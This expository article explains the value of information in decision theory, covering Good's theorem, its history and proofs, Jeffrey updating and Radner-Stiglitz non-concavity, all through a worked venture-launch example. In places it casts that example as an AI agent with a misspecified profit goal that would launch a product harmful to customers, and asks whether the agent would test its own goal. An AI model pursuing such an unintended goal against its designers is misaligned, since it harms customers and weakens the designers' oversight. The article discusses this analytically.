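# The value of information for expected-utility agents, and whether they would test their own goals

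## Choices, experiments and what counts as free information

In decision theory, the value of information is the amount an agent (a person, company or AI system) expects to gain by observing something before it chooses. For example, a market survey before a product launch is worth having only because some possible results would change the firm's decision. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published the definition in 1931. According to Pettigrew's *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (2024), Frank Ramsey, David Blackwell and I. J. Good each gave the same account independently, and philosophers of science mostly discuss Good's version while economists discuss Blackwell's.

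The first question is when an agent should value an experiment, and whether it can ever do better by turning one down. The second arises because designers can give an agent a goal they didn't intend. It is not obvious whether such an agent would want to run an experiment that could expose the mistake.

### States, acts and expected utility

The usual framework comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In it, *states* are ways the world might be that the agent can't control and is unsure about. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) gives the example of whether it will rain this afternoon. *Outcomes* are what the agent ultimately cares about, such as whether it gets wet on its walk. An *act* assigns an outcome to every state. For example, "walk without an umbrella" results in a wet walk if it rains and a dry one if it doesn't.

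Two sets of numbers complete the picture. The agent's *probabilities* measure how strongly it believes in each state, and they add up to 1. Its *utilities* measure how much it values each outcome. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of its utilities across the states, with each state weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) · U(a, s)

An expected-utility maximiser picks the act with the highest expected utility. It need not calculate expected utilities explicitly. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences over a rich enough set of acts satisfy a few coherence conditions, then there are probabilities and utilities for which the agent always ranks acts by expected utility. His theorem fixes the utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit, much as the same temperature can be 20 degrees Celsius or 68 Fahrenheit. This freedom causes trouble for an agent that is unsure which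 of two goals it has.

An agent must decide whether to launch a venture. It believes the venture is good with probability 0.6, in which case launching has utility 100, and bad with probability 0.4, in which case launching has utility −120. Holding back has utility 0 either way. The expected utility of launching is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12, slightly more than that of holding back, so the agent launches.

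### Experiments and what they are worth

If the agent can find out which state is true before it commits, it will launch if the venture is good and get 100, or hold back if the venture is bad and get 0. Its expected payoff is then 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60.

| | Good (0.6) | Bad (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 100 | −120 | 12 |
| Hold back now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn the truth, then choose | 100 | 0 | 60 |

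The value of perfect information in this problem is 60 − 12 = 48, and all of it comes from the bad state. In the good state the agent would have launched anyway, so learning the state adds nothing. In the bad state, which has probability 0.4, learning the state saves the agent 120, and 0.4 × 120 = 48.

The gain can also come from the favourable state. In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) describe an investor who can buy a bond with a sure utility of 1 or a stock that yields 3 with probability 2/3 and −4 with probability 1/3. The stock's expected utility is 2/3, so by default the investor buys the bond. As in the earlier problem, information has value only where it changes the choice. Learning the true state moves the investor from the bond to the stock with probability 2/3, for a gain of 2, so it is worth 4/3.

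An *experiment* is any observation with several possible results that the agent can make before it chooses. Formally, it is a *partition* of the states, which divides them into groups so that each state belongs to exactly one group. By running the experiment, the agent learns which group contains the true state. Learning the truth about the venture corresponds to the finest partition, with good in one group and bad in the other. The agent learns nothing from an experiment that leaves both states in a single group.

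The same definition covers fallible sources if the states are detailed enough. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow describe a gambler who listens to a tipster before betting on a horse called Red Rum. The two original states, a win and a loss, become four when each is divided according to whether the tipster forecasts a win or a loss. The gambler learns from the forecast which pair of states contains the true one, but is still uncertain whether the horse will win. The value of a fallible test of the venture depends on its error rates.

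After the experiment the agent has to revise its probabilities. The standard rule is *conditionalisation*: the new probability of a state is its old probability given what the agent observed, which is the old probability of the state and the observation together divided by the old probability of the observation:

P(s | e) = P(s and e) / P(e)

With that rule in hand, the value of an experiment E with possible results e is

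V(E) = Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e) − maxₐ EU(a)

where EU(a | e) is the expected utility of act a under the revised probabilities. The first term lets the agent pick a different best act for each result and averages over the results. The second is what the agent expects if it chooses now.

Everything in this formula is an expectation the agent forms beforehand, and a true result can still leave the agent worse off. In an example from Pettigrew, someone thinks it equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so the person stays in. Then they learn, correctly, that it is either sunny or windy. Conditionalisation raises the probability of each to 1/2, which raises the expected value of going out to 10, so they go out. But it is windy, and they get 6 instead of the 8 they would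 have got without the information.

Suppose the experiment only tells the person whether it is raining. Compared with staying in regardless, the person gains 6 if it is sunny, loses 2 if it is windy and breaks even if it is rainy. The average gain is 4/3, so the experiment is still a good bet. Good's theorem is the general result that free information never lowers expected utility, calculated before the result is known, although the person may still regret the experiment afterwards.

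### What "free" excludes

That theorem depends heavily on the information being free. In this literature, free information is the result of an experiment that costs nothing and leaves the available acts and their payoffs unchanged. Ahmed and Salow count as a cost anything the agent considers one, including money, time and opportunity. The theorem therefore doesn't require anyone to take a tax return to every accountant in town, or to read everything on a subject before writing a paper on it.

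Fees are the easy case because the agent can subtract them. If learning the truth about the venture costs 50, the agent should launch without learning it, because knowing the truth is worth only 48.

Delay can also reduce the value of learning first, though it is easier to overlook than a fee. Suppose that while the agent waits for its result, a rival enters the market and the payoff of a good venture falls from 100 to 70. Learning first then yields an expected 0.6 × 70 = 42, which is still better than the 12 expected from launching at once. If the payoff had fallen below 20, launching at once would have been better.

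The effort of thinking also counts in deciding whether information is free. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes Good's proviso, which covers both "collecting and using" the evidence, and using it can take more effort than collecting it. Halpern and Pass model an agent that reads a series of noisy signals about a single yes-or-no fact and loses a little utility for each signal it reads. After a certain number, the next signal is worth less than the effort of reading it, so the agent ignores the rest.

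The standard formula assigns no value to some information that people would gladly pay for. For example, a safe with a 40-digit binary combination contains a number between 1 and 1,000, and knowing the number is worth a million dollars. By the formula, the first 20 digits of the combination are worth nothing, because learning them doesn't change the probability of any number. In practice, they make an infeasible search feasible. The standard theory assumes an agent that can do such searches without time or effort.

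An experiment can also change the agent's options. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. Asked whether it is dry, he says he is sure, because he lit it a little while ago. The test was accurate, but it used up the match. An agent that could check its venture only by destroying the sole prototype would face the same problem. Savage argued informally that observation has value because "the person is free to ignore the observation", but that freedom is worth little if the experiment has removed the acts that were available before.

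A related requirement is *act-state independence*, which means that the probabilities of the states must not depend on which act the agent chooses or on whether it runs the experiment. Pettigrew notes that Savage's theory builds in the first half by using the same probabilities to evaluate every act. The second half fails if, for example, a market survey alerts competitors and so makes the venture more likely to be bad. The experiment may still change the agent's *beliefs* about the states, which is its purpose.

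The agent's preferences over consequences must also stay the same, which Wheeler lists among the assumptions behind Good's result. If inspecting the venture made the agent care about something other than its payoff, the "before" and "after" terms in the formula would measure different things, and subtracting one from the other would not give the value of information. This is mostly a curiosity for people, but it is a real possibility for an agent whose goal someone might rewrite because of a test.

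News can also please or distress a person in itself. Someone may dread a diagnosis so much that hearing it is a harm, whatever treatment it makes possible. The theory can handle this by assigning a utility to hearing the news, but the information is then no longer free. If learning that the venture is bad caused distress worth 120, the expected distress would be 0.4 × 120 = 48, exactly cancelling the value of knowing the truth.

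Good's theorem requires more than free information in this sense. As Skyrms points out, the proof also assumes that the agent is sure it will conditionalise on the result and then choose the best act by its new probabilities. The agent must therefore trust its later self, and even a free experiment cannot guarantee that trust.

### Three ways for a goal to be wrong

So far the agent has been unsure about the world but has taken its utilities as given. Now suppose the launch agent is an AI system that a company built to run ventures, and that the payoffs of 100 and −120 count only profit. The product would harm its customers, so under the *intended goal*, the goal the designers wanted the agent to pursue, launching it is worth −100 whether or not it makes money. A *misspecified goal* is a goal, or a probability distribution over goals, that differs from the intended goal.

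The simplest possibility is that the agent is certain of the wrong goal. It maximises profit and treats that as settled. It will value a market test at 48, as before, and the test will improve its choices by its own measure while having no bearing on the error. What does bear on the error is a *goal-checking experiment*, whose result is evidence about whether the agent's goal is the intended one. Asking the designers what they think of the planned launch would be an example. (Asking is only an experiment. Letting their answer decide whether the launch goes ahead is *deference*, which is a larger concession.)

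An agent can also spread its probability over several candidate goals. If it gives 0.9 to the profit goal and 0.1 to the goal that counts harm to customers, launching is worth 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 100 = 0.8, so the agent launches. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, launching is worth −10.4, so it does not launch. An agent of this kind can therefore go wrong by giving the intended goal too little probability. If it gives that goal zero probability, conditionalisation will keep it at zero whatever the agent observes.

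It can also go wrong in a less obvious way, because the zero and unit of utility are arbitrary. Averaging over two goals requires a common scale, which Savage's theorem doesn't supply, so somebody has to choose one and may choose badly. If the customers' harm is measured in units a tenth the size, launching scores −1,000 by that goal, and the agent with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the two goals refuses to launch.

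Finally, the agent may infer its goal from a feedback signal, such as people's ratings of its past launches. Suppose it starts at even odds between the two goals, and assumes that a rater will approve a profitable launch with probability 0.9 if profit is the intended goal and 0.3 if protecting customers matters more. Each approval then triples the odds in favour of profit, and after five approvals the odds are 243 to 1. But suppose the designers cared more about protecting customers, and the raters see only the accounts, so they would approve a profitable launch with probability 0.9 whichever goal was intended. The approvals then carry no information about the goal. The agent conditionalises correctly but becomes almost certain that the goal is profit, because it made a false assumption about how the ratings depend on the goal. More ratings of the same kind would only make it more certain.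 A useful experiment for checking the goal would have to test the raters by showing them customer complaints alongside the accounts and seeing whether they stop approving the launches.

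## Good's theorem and the case that free information never hurts

Whether an agent would want its goal tested depends partly on how it treats experiments in general. If Good's theorem applies, an agent that refuses free information gains nothing by its own standards and may lose a lot.

### The question Good was answering

Good proved the theorem in a three-page note in 1967, in reply to a puzzle the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. As Torsell explains, Ayer's target was the view that probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence. Suppose someone is thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. The hypothesis that Eclipse will win has one probability relative to the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, and another relative to that fact plus everything else the bettor knows about the race. On the logical view both probabilities are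 correct, because each follows from the meanings of the statements involved. Any sensible bettor would use the one based on more evidence, but the logical view gives no reason to do so. Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence requires people to use all the evidence they have, and Ayer asked what justified that principle.

Good answered that people should use more evidence because they can expect to make better decisions with it. He thought the main value of his note was that it connected Carnap's principle with maximising expected utility. He wrote that this connection had been "overlooked by seventeen distinguished philosophers of science", meaning Ayer and the people who had discussed Ayer's paper.

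This answer has an obvious gap, because Good's theorem is about evidence an agent could collect, whereas Carnap's principle is about evidence it already has. Good replied that existing evidence is like a written record, and that consulting a record is itself an observation. If consulting it takes practically no effort, the theorem applies, and it is worth reading the whole record.

### The theorem and its proof

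Suppose the launch agent can run a market survey at no cost. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the venture being good, and launching has a payoff of 100 if the venture is good and −120 if it is bad. The survey comes out favourable for 80% of good ventures and 30% of bad ones.

The theorem is that for any experiment E with possible results e,

Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ EU(a)

The difference between the two sides is V(E), the value of the experiment, so the theorem amounts to V(E) ≥ 0.

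The proof begins by working out how much each result contributes to the expected utility of each act. For act a and result e, call this contribution g(a, e):

g(a, e) = P(e) · EU(a | e) = Σₛ P(e) · P(s | e) · U(a, s) = Σₛ P(s and e) · U(a, s)

Multiplying by P(e) doesn't change which act is best after e, so the left side of the theorem equals Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e).

Exactly one result will occur. Adding P(s and e) over all the results therefore gives P(s), and adding up an act's contributions gives its ordinary expected utility:

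Σₑ g(a, e) = Σₛ P(s) · U(a, s) = EU(a)

So the right side of the theorem equals maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e). The two sides differ only in whether the agent takes the maximum before or after summing over e.

Finally, let a* be the act the agent would choose now. For every result e, the best act given e contributes at least as much as a* does:

maxₐ g(a, e) ≥ g(a*, e)

Adding this up over all the results gives

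Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e) ≥ Σₑ g(a*, e) = EU(a*) = maxₐ EU(a)

which is the theorem.

The table gives the contributions for the survey. The probability that the venture is good and the survey is favourable is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the probability that the venture is bad and the survey is favourable is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Launching after a favourable survey therefore contributes 0.48 × 100 − 0.12 × 120 = 33.6.

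| | Favourable | Unfavourable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 33.6 | −21.6 | 12 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best act for each result | 33.6 | 0 | 33.6 |

An agent that chooses now has to pick one row and take its total. An agent that runs the survey first can pick the best entry in each column, for a total of 33.6. It could still pick the same row in every column, by launching regardless of what the survey finds, and would then get 12, the same as without the survey. Being able to switch rows is therefore worth 33.6 − 12 = 21.6, a little under half the value of knowing the truth.

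Pettigrew reaches the same conclusion through the *sure-thing principle*, one of the axioms of Savage's decision theory. Savage illustrates it with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Democrats would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Republicans would win. He should buy it without waiting to find out. Similarly, whether the launch agent sees a favourable or an unfavourable survey, it will then choose an act that is at least as good, by its new probabilities, as the one it would have chosen without looking. Since the agent would be content to have looked in either case, it should prefer to look.

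### When the gain is more than zero

The proof also gives an exact expression for the gain:

V(E) = Σₑ P(e) · [maxₐ EU(a | e) − EU(a* | e)]

No term in this sum can be negative, so the total is positive exactly when at least one result has positive probability and would make the agent's present choice suboptimal. Pettigrew concludes that taking free evidence is always rationally permissible, and is rationally required when the evidence might have this effect.

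Evidence can change an agent's probabilities and still have no value. Suppose a weaker survey is favourable for 60% of good ventures and 50% of bad ones. After a favourable result, the probability that the venture is good rises from 0.6 to about 0.64, and the agent launches. After an unfavourable result, it falls to 6/11, or about 0.55, and launching has expected utility (6/11) × 100 − (5/11) × 120 = 0, the same as holding back. Launching is at least as good as holding back whatever the survey finds, so the survey is worth nothing.

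This case also shows why the condition needs careful wording. Torsell says the gain is strictly positive unless the set of best acts is the same for every result. Here holding back is among the best acts only after an unfavourable result, so the sets differ, but the gain is still zero.

The theorem also applies to a choice between more and less detailed information. Suppose one version of the survey reports only "favourable" or "unfavourable", while a fuller version reports the same result and adds a breakdown by region. The agent can treat the breakdown as a further free experiment and apply the theorem again after either result. The fuller version is therefore worth at least as much as the shorter one, whatever the decision.

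### The proof by convexity

A second proof is easier to picture. Let p be the probability that the venture is good. The expected utility of launching is 100p − 120(1 − p) = 220p − 120, which is a straight line when plotted against p. Holding back is a flat line at zero. The agent picks whichever line is higher, so the best expected utility it can get is

φ(p) = max(220p − 120, 0)

The graph of φ is flat up to p = 6/11 and then rises to 100 at p = 1. It is *convex*, which means that a straight line joining any two points on the graph never goes below it. Adding more acts would add more straight lines, but φ would still be convex because the upper edge of any set of straight lines is convex.

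The survey changes p from 0.6 to either 0.8 or 0.3. A favourable result has probability 0.6 and an unfavourable one 0.4, so the average of the new values is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is where the agent started. This holds for every experiment, because

Σₑ P(e) · P(s | e) = Σₑ P(s and e) = P(s)

A *prior* is a probability before the experiment, and a *posterior* is the probability after it. The equation means that the expected posterior equals the prior.

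The last step is Jensen's inequality, a standard result about convex functions. The average of a convex function over several points is at least its value at the average point. Writing pₑ for the posterior after result e,

Σₑ P(e) · φ(pₑ) ≥ φ(Σₑ P(e) · pₑ) = φ(p)

The left side is the expected utility of running the experiment first, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. For the survey, φ(0.8) = 56 and φ(0.3) = 0, so the left side is 0.6 × 56 = 33.6. The right side is φ(0.6) = 12. With more than two states, p becomes a list of probabilities and the lines become planes, but the argument is the same.

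The graph also shows why the weaker survey was worthless. The survey leaves p at either 0.64 or 0.55, and both points lie on the line for launching, with the lower one at the corner. Because that line is straight, the agent's expected utility averaged over the two results is the same as it would be without the survey. An experiment has value only if some result could move p past a corner, to where a different act is best.

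### Why an agent can't expect to be persuaded

A person's probability now should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have after seeing new evidence. Skyrms describes the case in which the later probability is certain: "If you know where you're going, you're already there." The same holds when it is uncertain, because evidence that would raise a probability if it came out one way must lower it if it came out the other way, and the two effects have to balance. Someone who is 60% sure that a venture is good therefore can't consistently expect to be surer after reading a survey, if "surer" means that their probability will be higher on average. If they expected to average 70% after reading it, they should be 70% sure already.

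The agent can still think that one direction is more likely. An experiment might have a 0.9 chance of raising its probability from 0.6 to 0.65 and a 0.1 chance of lowering it to 0.15. The agent would be 90% confident that its probability would rise, but a fall would be nine times as large as a rise.

An agent that broke this rule could lose money for certain. Suppose it gives the venture a 0.6 probability of being good today and knows it will give it 0.7 tomorrow, whatever it learns. Today it regards 0.6 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the venture is good, so it will sell one at that price. Tomorrow it will buy the ticket back for 0.7. It loses 0.1 whether the venture is good or bad. The person it trades with needs no special knowledge to arrange this.

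The agent cannot predict whether the survey will raise or lower its probability that the venture is good, but someone who already knows that the venture is bad will expect the survey to lower it. A bad venture gets a favourable result with probability 0.3 and an unfavourable one with probability 0.7, so the agent's posterior will average 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. The same is true of beliefs about goals. An agent that gives the profit goal a probability of 0.9 must expect that probability to remain 0.9, on average, after it asks its designers what they want. Designers who know that they meant something else can reasonably expect their answer to lower it.

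The agent can expect its prospects to improve, even though it can't expect its probabilities to move in a known direction. The expected utility of launching becomes 56 after a favourable survey and −54 after an unfavourable one, which average to the original 12, while holding back stays at 0. On average, the survey doesn't raise the expected utility of either act, so the whole gain comes from being able to choose between them after seeing the result.

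### Ramsey, Hosiasson and Savage

Others had proved the result before Good and asked the question before Ayer. Torsell traces the puzzle to C. D. Broad's *Perception, Physics, and Reality* (1914) and John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Keynes asked whether, given two equal probabilities, people should prefer to act on the one based on more knowledge, a question he found "highly perplexing".

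Keynes's younger colleague at Cambridge, Frank Ramsey, worked out an answer on two manuscript pages in the 1920s. He died in January 1930, and the pages were published only sixty years later. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, used the convexity argument. His agent sets the values of continuous variables rather than choosing from a short list of acts. Ramsey proved that for such an agent φ is strictly convex, with no straight stretches, so the gain is positive unless the new information is irrelevant to the proposition the agent is unsure about.

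This conclusion is stronger than Good's, and it requires a choice that the agent can adjust finely. Suppose the launch agent must decide what share x of its factory to give to the new product. The ideal share is 1 if the venture is good and 0 if it is bad, and the agent's utility is minus the square of its distance from the ideal. Its best choice is x = p, the probability that the venture is good, which gives an expected utility of φ(p) = −p(1 − p). The weaker survey, which was worth nothing when the agent could only launch or hold back, now moves x from 0.6 to either 0.64 or 0.55, and is worth about 0.002. Any relevant evidence will change a finely adjustable choice at least slightly.

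The same utility function can measure the accuracy of a forecast, if x is the probability that a forecaster announces. This suggests that evidence has value even for someone with no practical decision to make. Pettigrew describes a theorem by Graham Oddie which shows that gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of a person's probabilities and very often raises it.

In Hosiasson's 1931 paper, a bettor faces a long series of similar bets and may or may not know more about each one. Torsell illustrates the argument with a bag of biased coins, in which red coins land heads with probability 0.8, blue coins with probability 0.3, and the average coin with probability 0.5. Suppose there are 100 tosses, 40 of them with red coins, and on each toss the bettor must stake 1 at even odds on heads or tails. A bettor who can't see the colours has an expected gain of zero on either bet. A bettor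 who sees them will bet on heads for the red coins, with an expected gain of 0.6 a toss, and on tails for the blue coins, with an expected gain of 0.4 a toss, so the total expected gain is 40 × 0.6 + 60 × 0.4 = 48.

Hosiasson gave two versions of the argument. In one, she assumed that the coins land heads exactly as often as their probabilities suggest, so that the better-informed bettor actually ends up with at least as much. She was dissatisfied with this version because she saw no necessary connection between probabilities and frequencies. In the other, she compared only sums of expected gains, as Good later did. In both, a bettor who knows the colour can still make the bet that looks best without knowing it on every toss, so choosing toss by toss can't have a lower expected value.

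Pettigrew credits Janina Hosiasson with the theorem, and even with the more general result about fuller and shorter experiments. Torsell finds her argument substantially similar to Good's but points out that she proved it for one highly structured series of bets, while Good's proof covers any decision problem in Savage's framework. Since the core inequality is the same, it seems fair to credit her with having the idea first and Good with stating it generally.

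Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) has a section on the value of observation and an appendix on convex functions, and Skyrms finds a form of Good's theorem there. Good cited later textbook treatments by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer (1961) and by Dennis Lindley (1965). By 1967 the mathematics was fairly well known among statisticians, and Good's note was new in using it to answer a philosopher's question.

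### Evidence that never becomes certain

Good's agent learns its result for certain, but real evidence is often less clear. Suppose the launch agent overhears a conversation in a noisy café about whether a rival is preparing a competing product. It can't be sure of any sentence it hears, but it comes away either more or less confident that a rival is preparing one.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, which he called *probability kinematics*. The experience directly changes the probabilities of the members of some partition, here "rival" and "no rival". Probabilities conditional on each member stay as they were. The new probability of any state s is then

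P_new(s) = Σᵢ P_new(cᵢ) · P(s | cᵢ)

where the cᵢ are the members of the partition. Ordinary conditionalisation is the special case in which one member gets probability 1.

Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, showed that Good's result survives this change. As Skyrms presents the proof, the trick is to find something that the agent does learn for certain, namely what its own new probabilities are. "After listening, I will give 'no rival' a probability of 0.9" is a proposition like any other, and the agent can ask beforehand how likely it is and what would follow from it. The proof needs one further condition, which Skyrms calls (M):

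P(q | my later probabilities will be P*) = P*(q)

An agent that satisfies (M) trusts the coming experience. Its current probability for "no rival", conditional on its final probability for "no rival" being 0.9, is 0.9. Good's proof then works as before, with the possible final probabilities replacing the results e.

For example, suppose the venture is good with probability 0.8 if there is no rival and 0.3 if there is one, and the agent initially gives "no rival" a probability of 0.6. It thinks eavesdropping is equally likely to move this probability to 0.9 or to 0.3. The probability of a good venture will then be either 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 or 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. Launching has an expected utility of 45 in the first case, and the agent holds back in the second. Eavesdropping first therefore has an expected utility of 0.5 × 45 = 22.5, compared with 12 for launching at once,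 even though the agent never becomes certain whether there is a rival.

Skyrms then noticed that the convexity proof requires even less, only that φ is convex and that the expected posterior equals the prior, which (M) guarantees. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent's beliefs change, so it applies even if the agent has no partition in mind, or makes no outside observation and simply thinks. If the agent expects to learn from the process, in the sense of (M), it should expect to choose at least as well afterwards.

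Condition (M) is also reasonable in its own right. Skyrms argues that an agent is safe from guaranteed losses on bets made at different times, like the loss in the ticket example, if and only if it satisfies (M). An agent that conditionalises on the results of an ordinary experiment satisfies (M) automatically. Ulysses violates it because he expects the Sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are harmless.

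The theorem can also cover an endless series of experiments. If the expected next probability always equals the present one, the successive probabilities form a *martingale*, and with probability 1 they converge to a limit. For someone repeatedly tossing a coin of unknown bias, the limit is in effect the coin's true chance of landing heads. If the whole series is free and takes no time, deciding after it is at least as good in expectation as deciding now.

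### What the proof assumes

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false". The algebra is sound, so any counterexample has to break one of the assumptions behind it. There are quite a few:

- The agent ranks acts by expected utility, and act-state independence holds. If choosing an act were itself evidence about the state, the factor P(s and e) would vary from act to act. If running the experiment affected the states, the two sides of the inequality would need different values of P(s).
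- The experiment is free. Skyrms extended the proof to cases in which an act and a state together fix only the chances of the outcomes, but the experiment's result must leave those chances and the outcomes' utilities alone.
- The possible results form a partition, and the agent learns the true one. Without this the contributions g(a, e) need not add up to EU(a). Pettigrew has an example in which the possible pieces of evidence are all true but overlap, and an agent that conditionalises on them is led into a losing bet every time.
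- The agent will revise its probabilities by conditionalisation, or at least in a way that satisfies (M), and is certain of this beforehand. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him conditionalise on the opposite of whatever he observes.
- The agent will then choose the best act by its new probabilities, and is certain of this too. Skyrms's example is a compulsive loser, who updates correctly and then picks the worst act. With the launch agent's survey, such a person would hold back after a favourable result and launch after an unfavourable one, for an expected utility of −21.6.
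- The agent does eventually choose. If another free experiment were always on offer and the agent always took it, it would never act at all.
- The agent's utilities are the same before and after the experiment.

The assumptions about the agent's later self are easy to miss because the formula has no symbol for them, only a "max" in place of the later choice.

The proof does not require the agent's probabilities to be accurate, or its utilities to be the ones anybody wanted it to have. This makes the theorem very general, but it also limits what the theorem guarantees for anyone other than the agent. Suppose the launch agent cares only about profit and initially gives the venture an even chance of being good. Launching then has expected utility −10, so the agent would not launch without the survey. With the survey, it launches if the result is favourable, which has probability 0.55. This raises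 its expected profit from 0 to 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 120 = 22. But launching is worth −100 under the goal the designers intended, so the free survey lowers expected utility under that goal from 0 to 0.55 × −100 = −55.

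## How much an experiment is worth when it has a price

A free experiment is worth running if it could change the agent's choice, but one with a price must be worth more than it costs. If the agent can run only one of several experiments, it should choose the one whose value exceeds its price by the most.

### A test that is sometimes wrong

Suppose the launch agent can buy a test that gives the right answer with probability q, whether the venture is good or bad. Without the test, the agent launches and has an expected utility of 12.

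If q is 0.8, the probability that the venture is good and the test is favourable is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the probability that the venture is bad and the test is favourable is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Launching after a favourable result contributes 0.48 × 100 − 0.08 × 120 = 38.4. Launching after an unfavourable result would contribute 0.12 × 100 − 0.32 × 120 = −26.4, so the agent does not launch. The test raises the expected value from 12 to 38.4, so it is worth 26.4, which is the loss it lets the agent avoid.

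For any q, launching after an unfavourable result contributes 60(1 − q) − 48q = 60 − 108q. The agent gains by holding back only if this is negative, which requires q to be above 60/108, or about 55.6%. For a test that is right at least half the time,

V(q) = max(108q − 60, 0)

| Accuracy | Contribution of launching after an unfavourable result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.6 | 0 |
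| 60% | −4.8 | 4.8 |
| 80% | −26.4 | 26.4 |
| 95% | −42.6 | 42.6 |
| 100% | −48 | 48 |

An unfavourable result from the 55% test lowers the probability that the venture is good from 0.6 to about 0.551. Launching is still the better choice, so the agent shouldn't pay anything for the test. (A test that is right only 20% of the time is worth as much as one that is right 80% of the time, because the agent can reverse its results.)

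A less accurate test can be the better buy if it costs less. If the 80% test costs 10 and the 95% test costs 30, the 80% test leaves 16.4 after its cost and the 95% test leaves 12.6.

Subtracting a price in this way treats utility as if it were money. Poh and Horvitz (1996), in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, define the value of perfect information as the largest payment that leaves the agent no worse off than it would be without the information. In general, this equals the difference in expected utility only for a risk-neutral agent. An agent with 144 in the bank, whose utility is the square root of its total wealth, is too cautious to launch without information. It would pay about 55.5 to learn the truth, compared with 48 for the risk-neutral agent. Caution raises the price here because this agent can profit from a good venture only if it gets the information.

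### Why a little information can be worth nothing

For the launch agent, the first 5.6 percentage points of accuracy above a coin toss are worth nothing, and each point after that is worth 1.08. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that this pattern is common. Most goods, by contrast, have diminishing returns, so the first unit is worth the most. A curve with diminishing returns is *concave*, so economists call Radner and Stiglitz's result the non-concavity of the value of information.

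One consequence is that demand for information can jump. Suppose a laboratory charges a fixed price for each percentage point of accuracy above 50. A perfect test has 50 such points and is worth 48, or 0.96 a point. The agent buys all 50 points if the price is below 0.96 and none if it is above, so it never buys a moderately accurate test. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) lists other consequences, including a tendency for people to specialise in producing information.

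The theorem covers more than choices between two acts. Radner and Stiglitz give each experiment a number, starting at zero for one that reveals nothing. They assume that the probabilities of the results change smoothly near zero, and that the agent's best choice also changes continuously, starting from a single act that it would choose whatever the result. Under these conditions, the marginal value of information at zero is zero.

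The factory example from the previous section meets these conditions. The agent chooses what share of its factory to give the new product, and any relevant evidence has some value. But a 51% test is worth only about 0.00009 and a 60% test about 0.009, so a test ten times as far above 50% is worth a hundred times as much. A weak test changes the best share only slightly, and being slightly off the best share lowers expected utility very little, so the agent gains very little by correcting it.

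The result fails if the agent starts out indifferent. If the venture is good with probability 6/11, launching and holding back are equally good, and even a 51% test is worth about 1.1 because either result makes one option better than the other. De Lara and Gilotte, in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, found a condition on the experiments alone under which the marginal value of information starts at zero for every agent. When the condition fails, there is some decision problem for which it does not start at zero.

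How to measure an amount of information is also open to dispute. Instead of a slightly informative test, a laboratory could sell a 1% chance of learning the whole truth. That chance is worth 0.48 to the launch agent and a 2% chance is worth 0.96, so even a very small chance has some value. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures information by how far the agent's probabilities are expected to move, using for example the fall in entropy (a standard measure of uncertainty). The value of information is then concave if the agent can pick the most useful experiment of each size, but almost never concave if it always gets the least useful one. Non-concavity therefore depends partly on which small experiments are for sale. It still arises for an agent that can only make a weak test slightly less weak, and Chade and Schlee conclude that it is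 hard to rule out in any very general model.

### When one experiment is better for every decision

The value of a test depends on the agent's probabilities and payoffs, but some experiments are better than others for every agent. For example, the 80% test is better than the 60% test because anyone who has the first can reproduce the second. They run the 80% test and reverse its result with probability 1/3, which gives the right answer with probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6.

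A *garbling* of an experiment is another experiment made by adding noise to its results. The noise may depend on the result but not on the true state. Forgetting part of a result also counts. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the example of one reading of an instrument, which is a garbling of two independent readings because it is equivalent to taking both and forgetting the second.

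Blackwell's theorem is that one experiment is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem, whatever the prior and payoffs, if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds an equivalent condition about strategies, which is that an agent can achieve anything with the first experiment that it can achieve with the second.

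One direction is easy to prove. An agent with the better experiment can add the noise itself and act as it would have on the garbled result, so it can't do worse, and it may do better by leaving the noise out. Good's theorem is the special case in which the noise removes all the information from the result.

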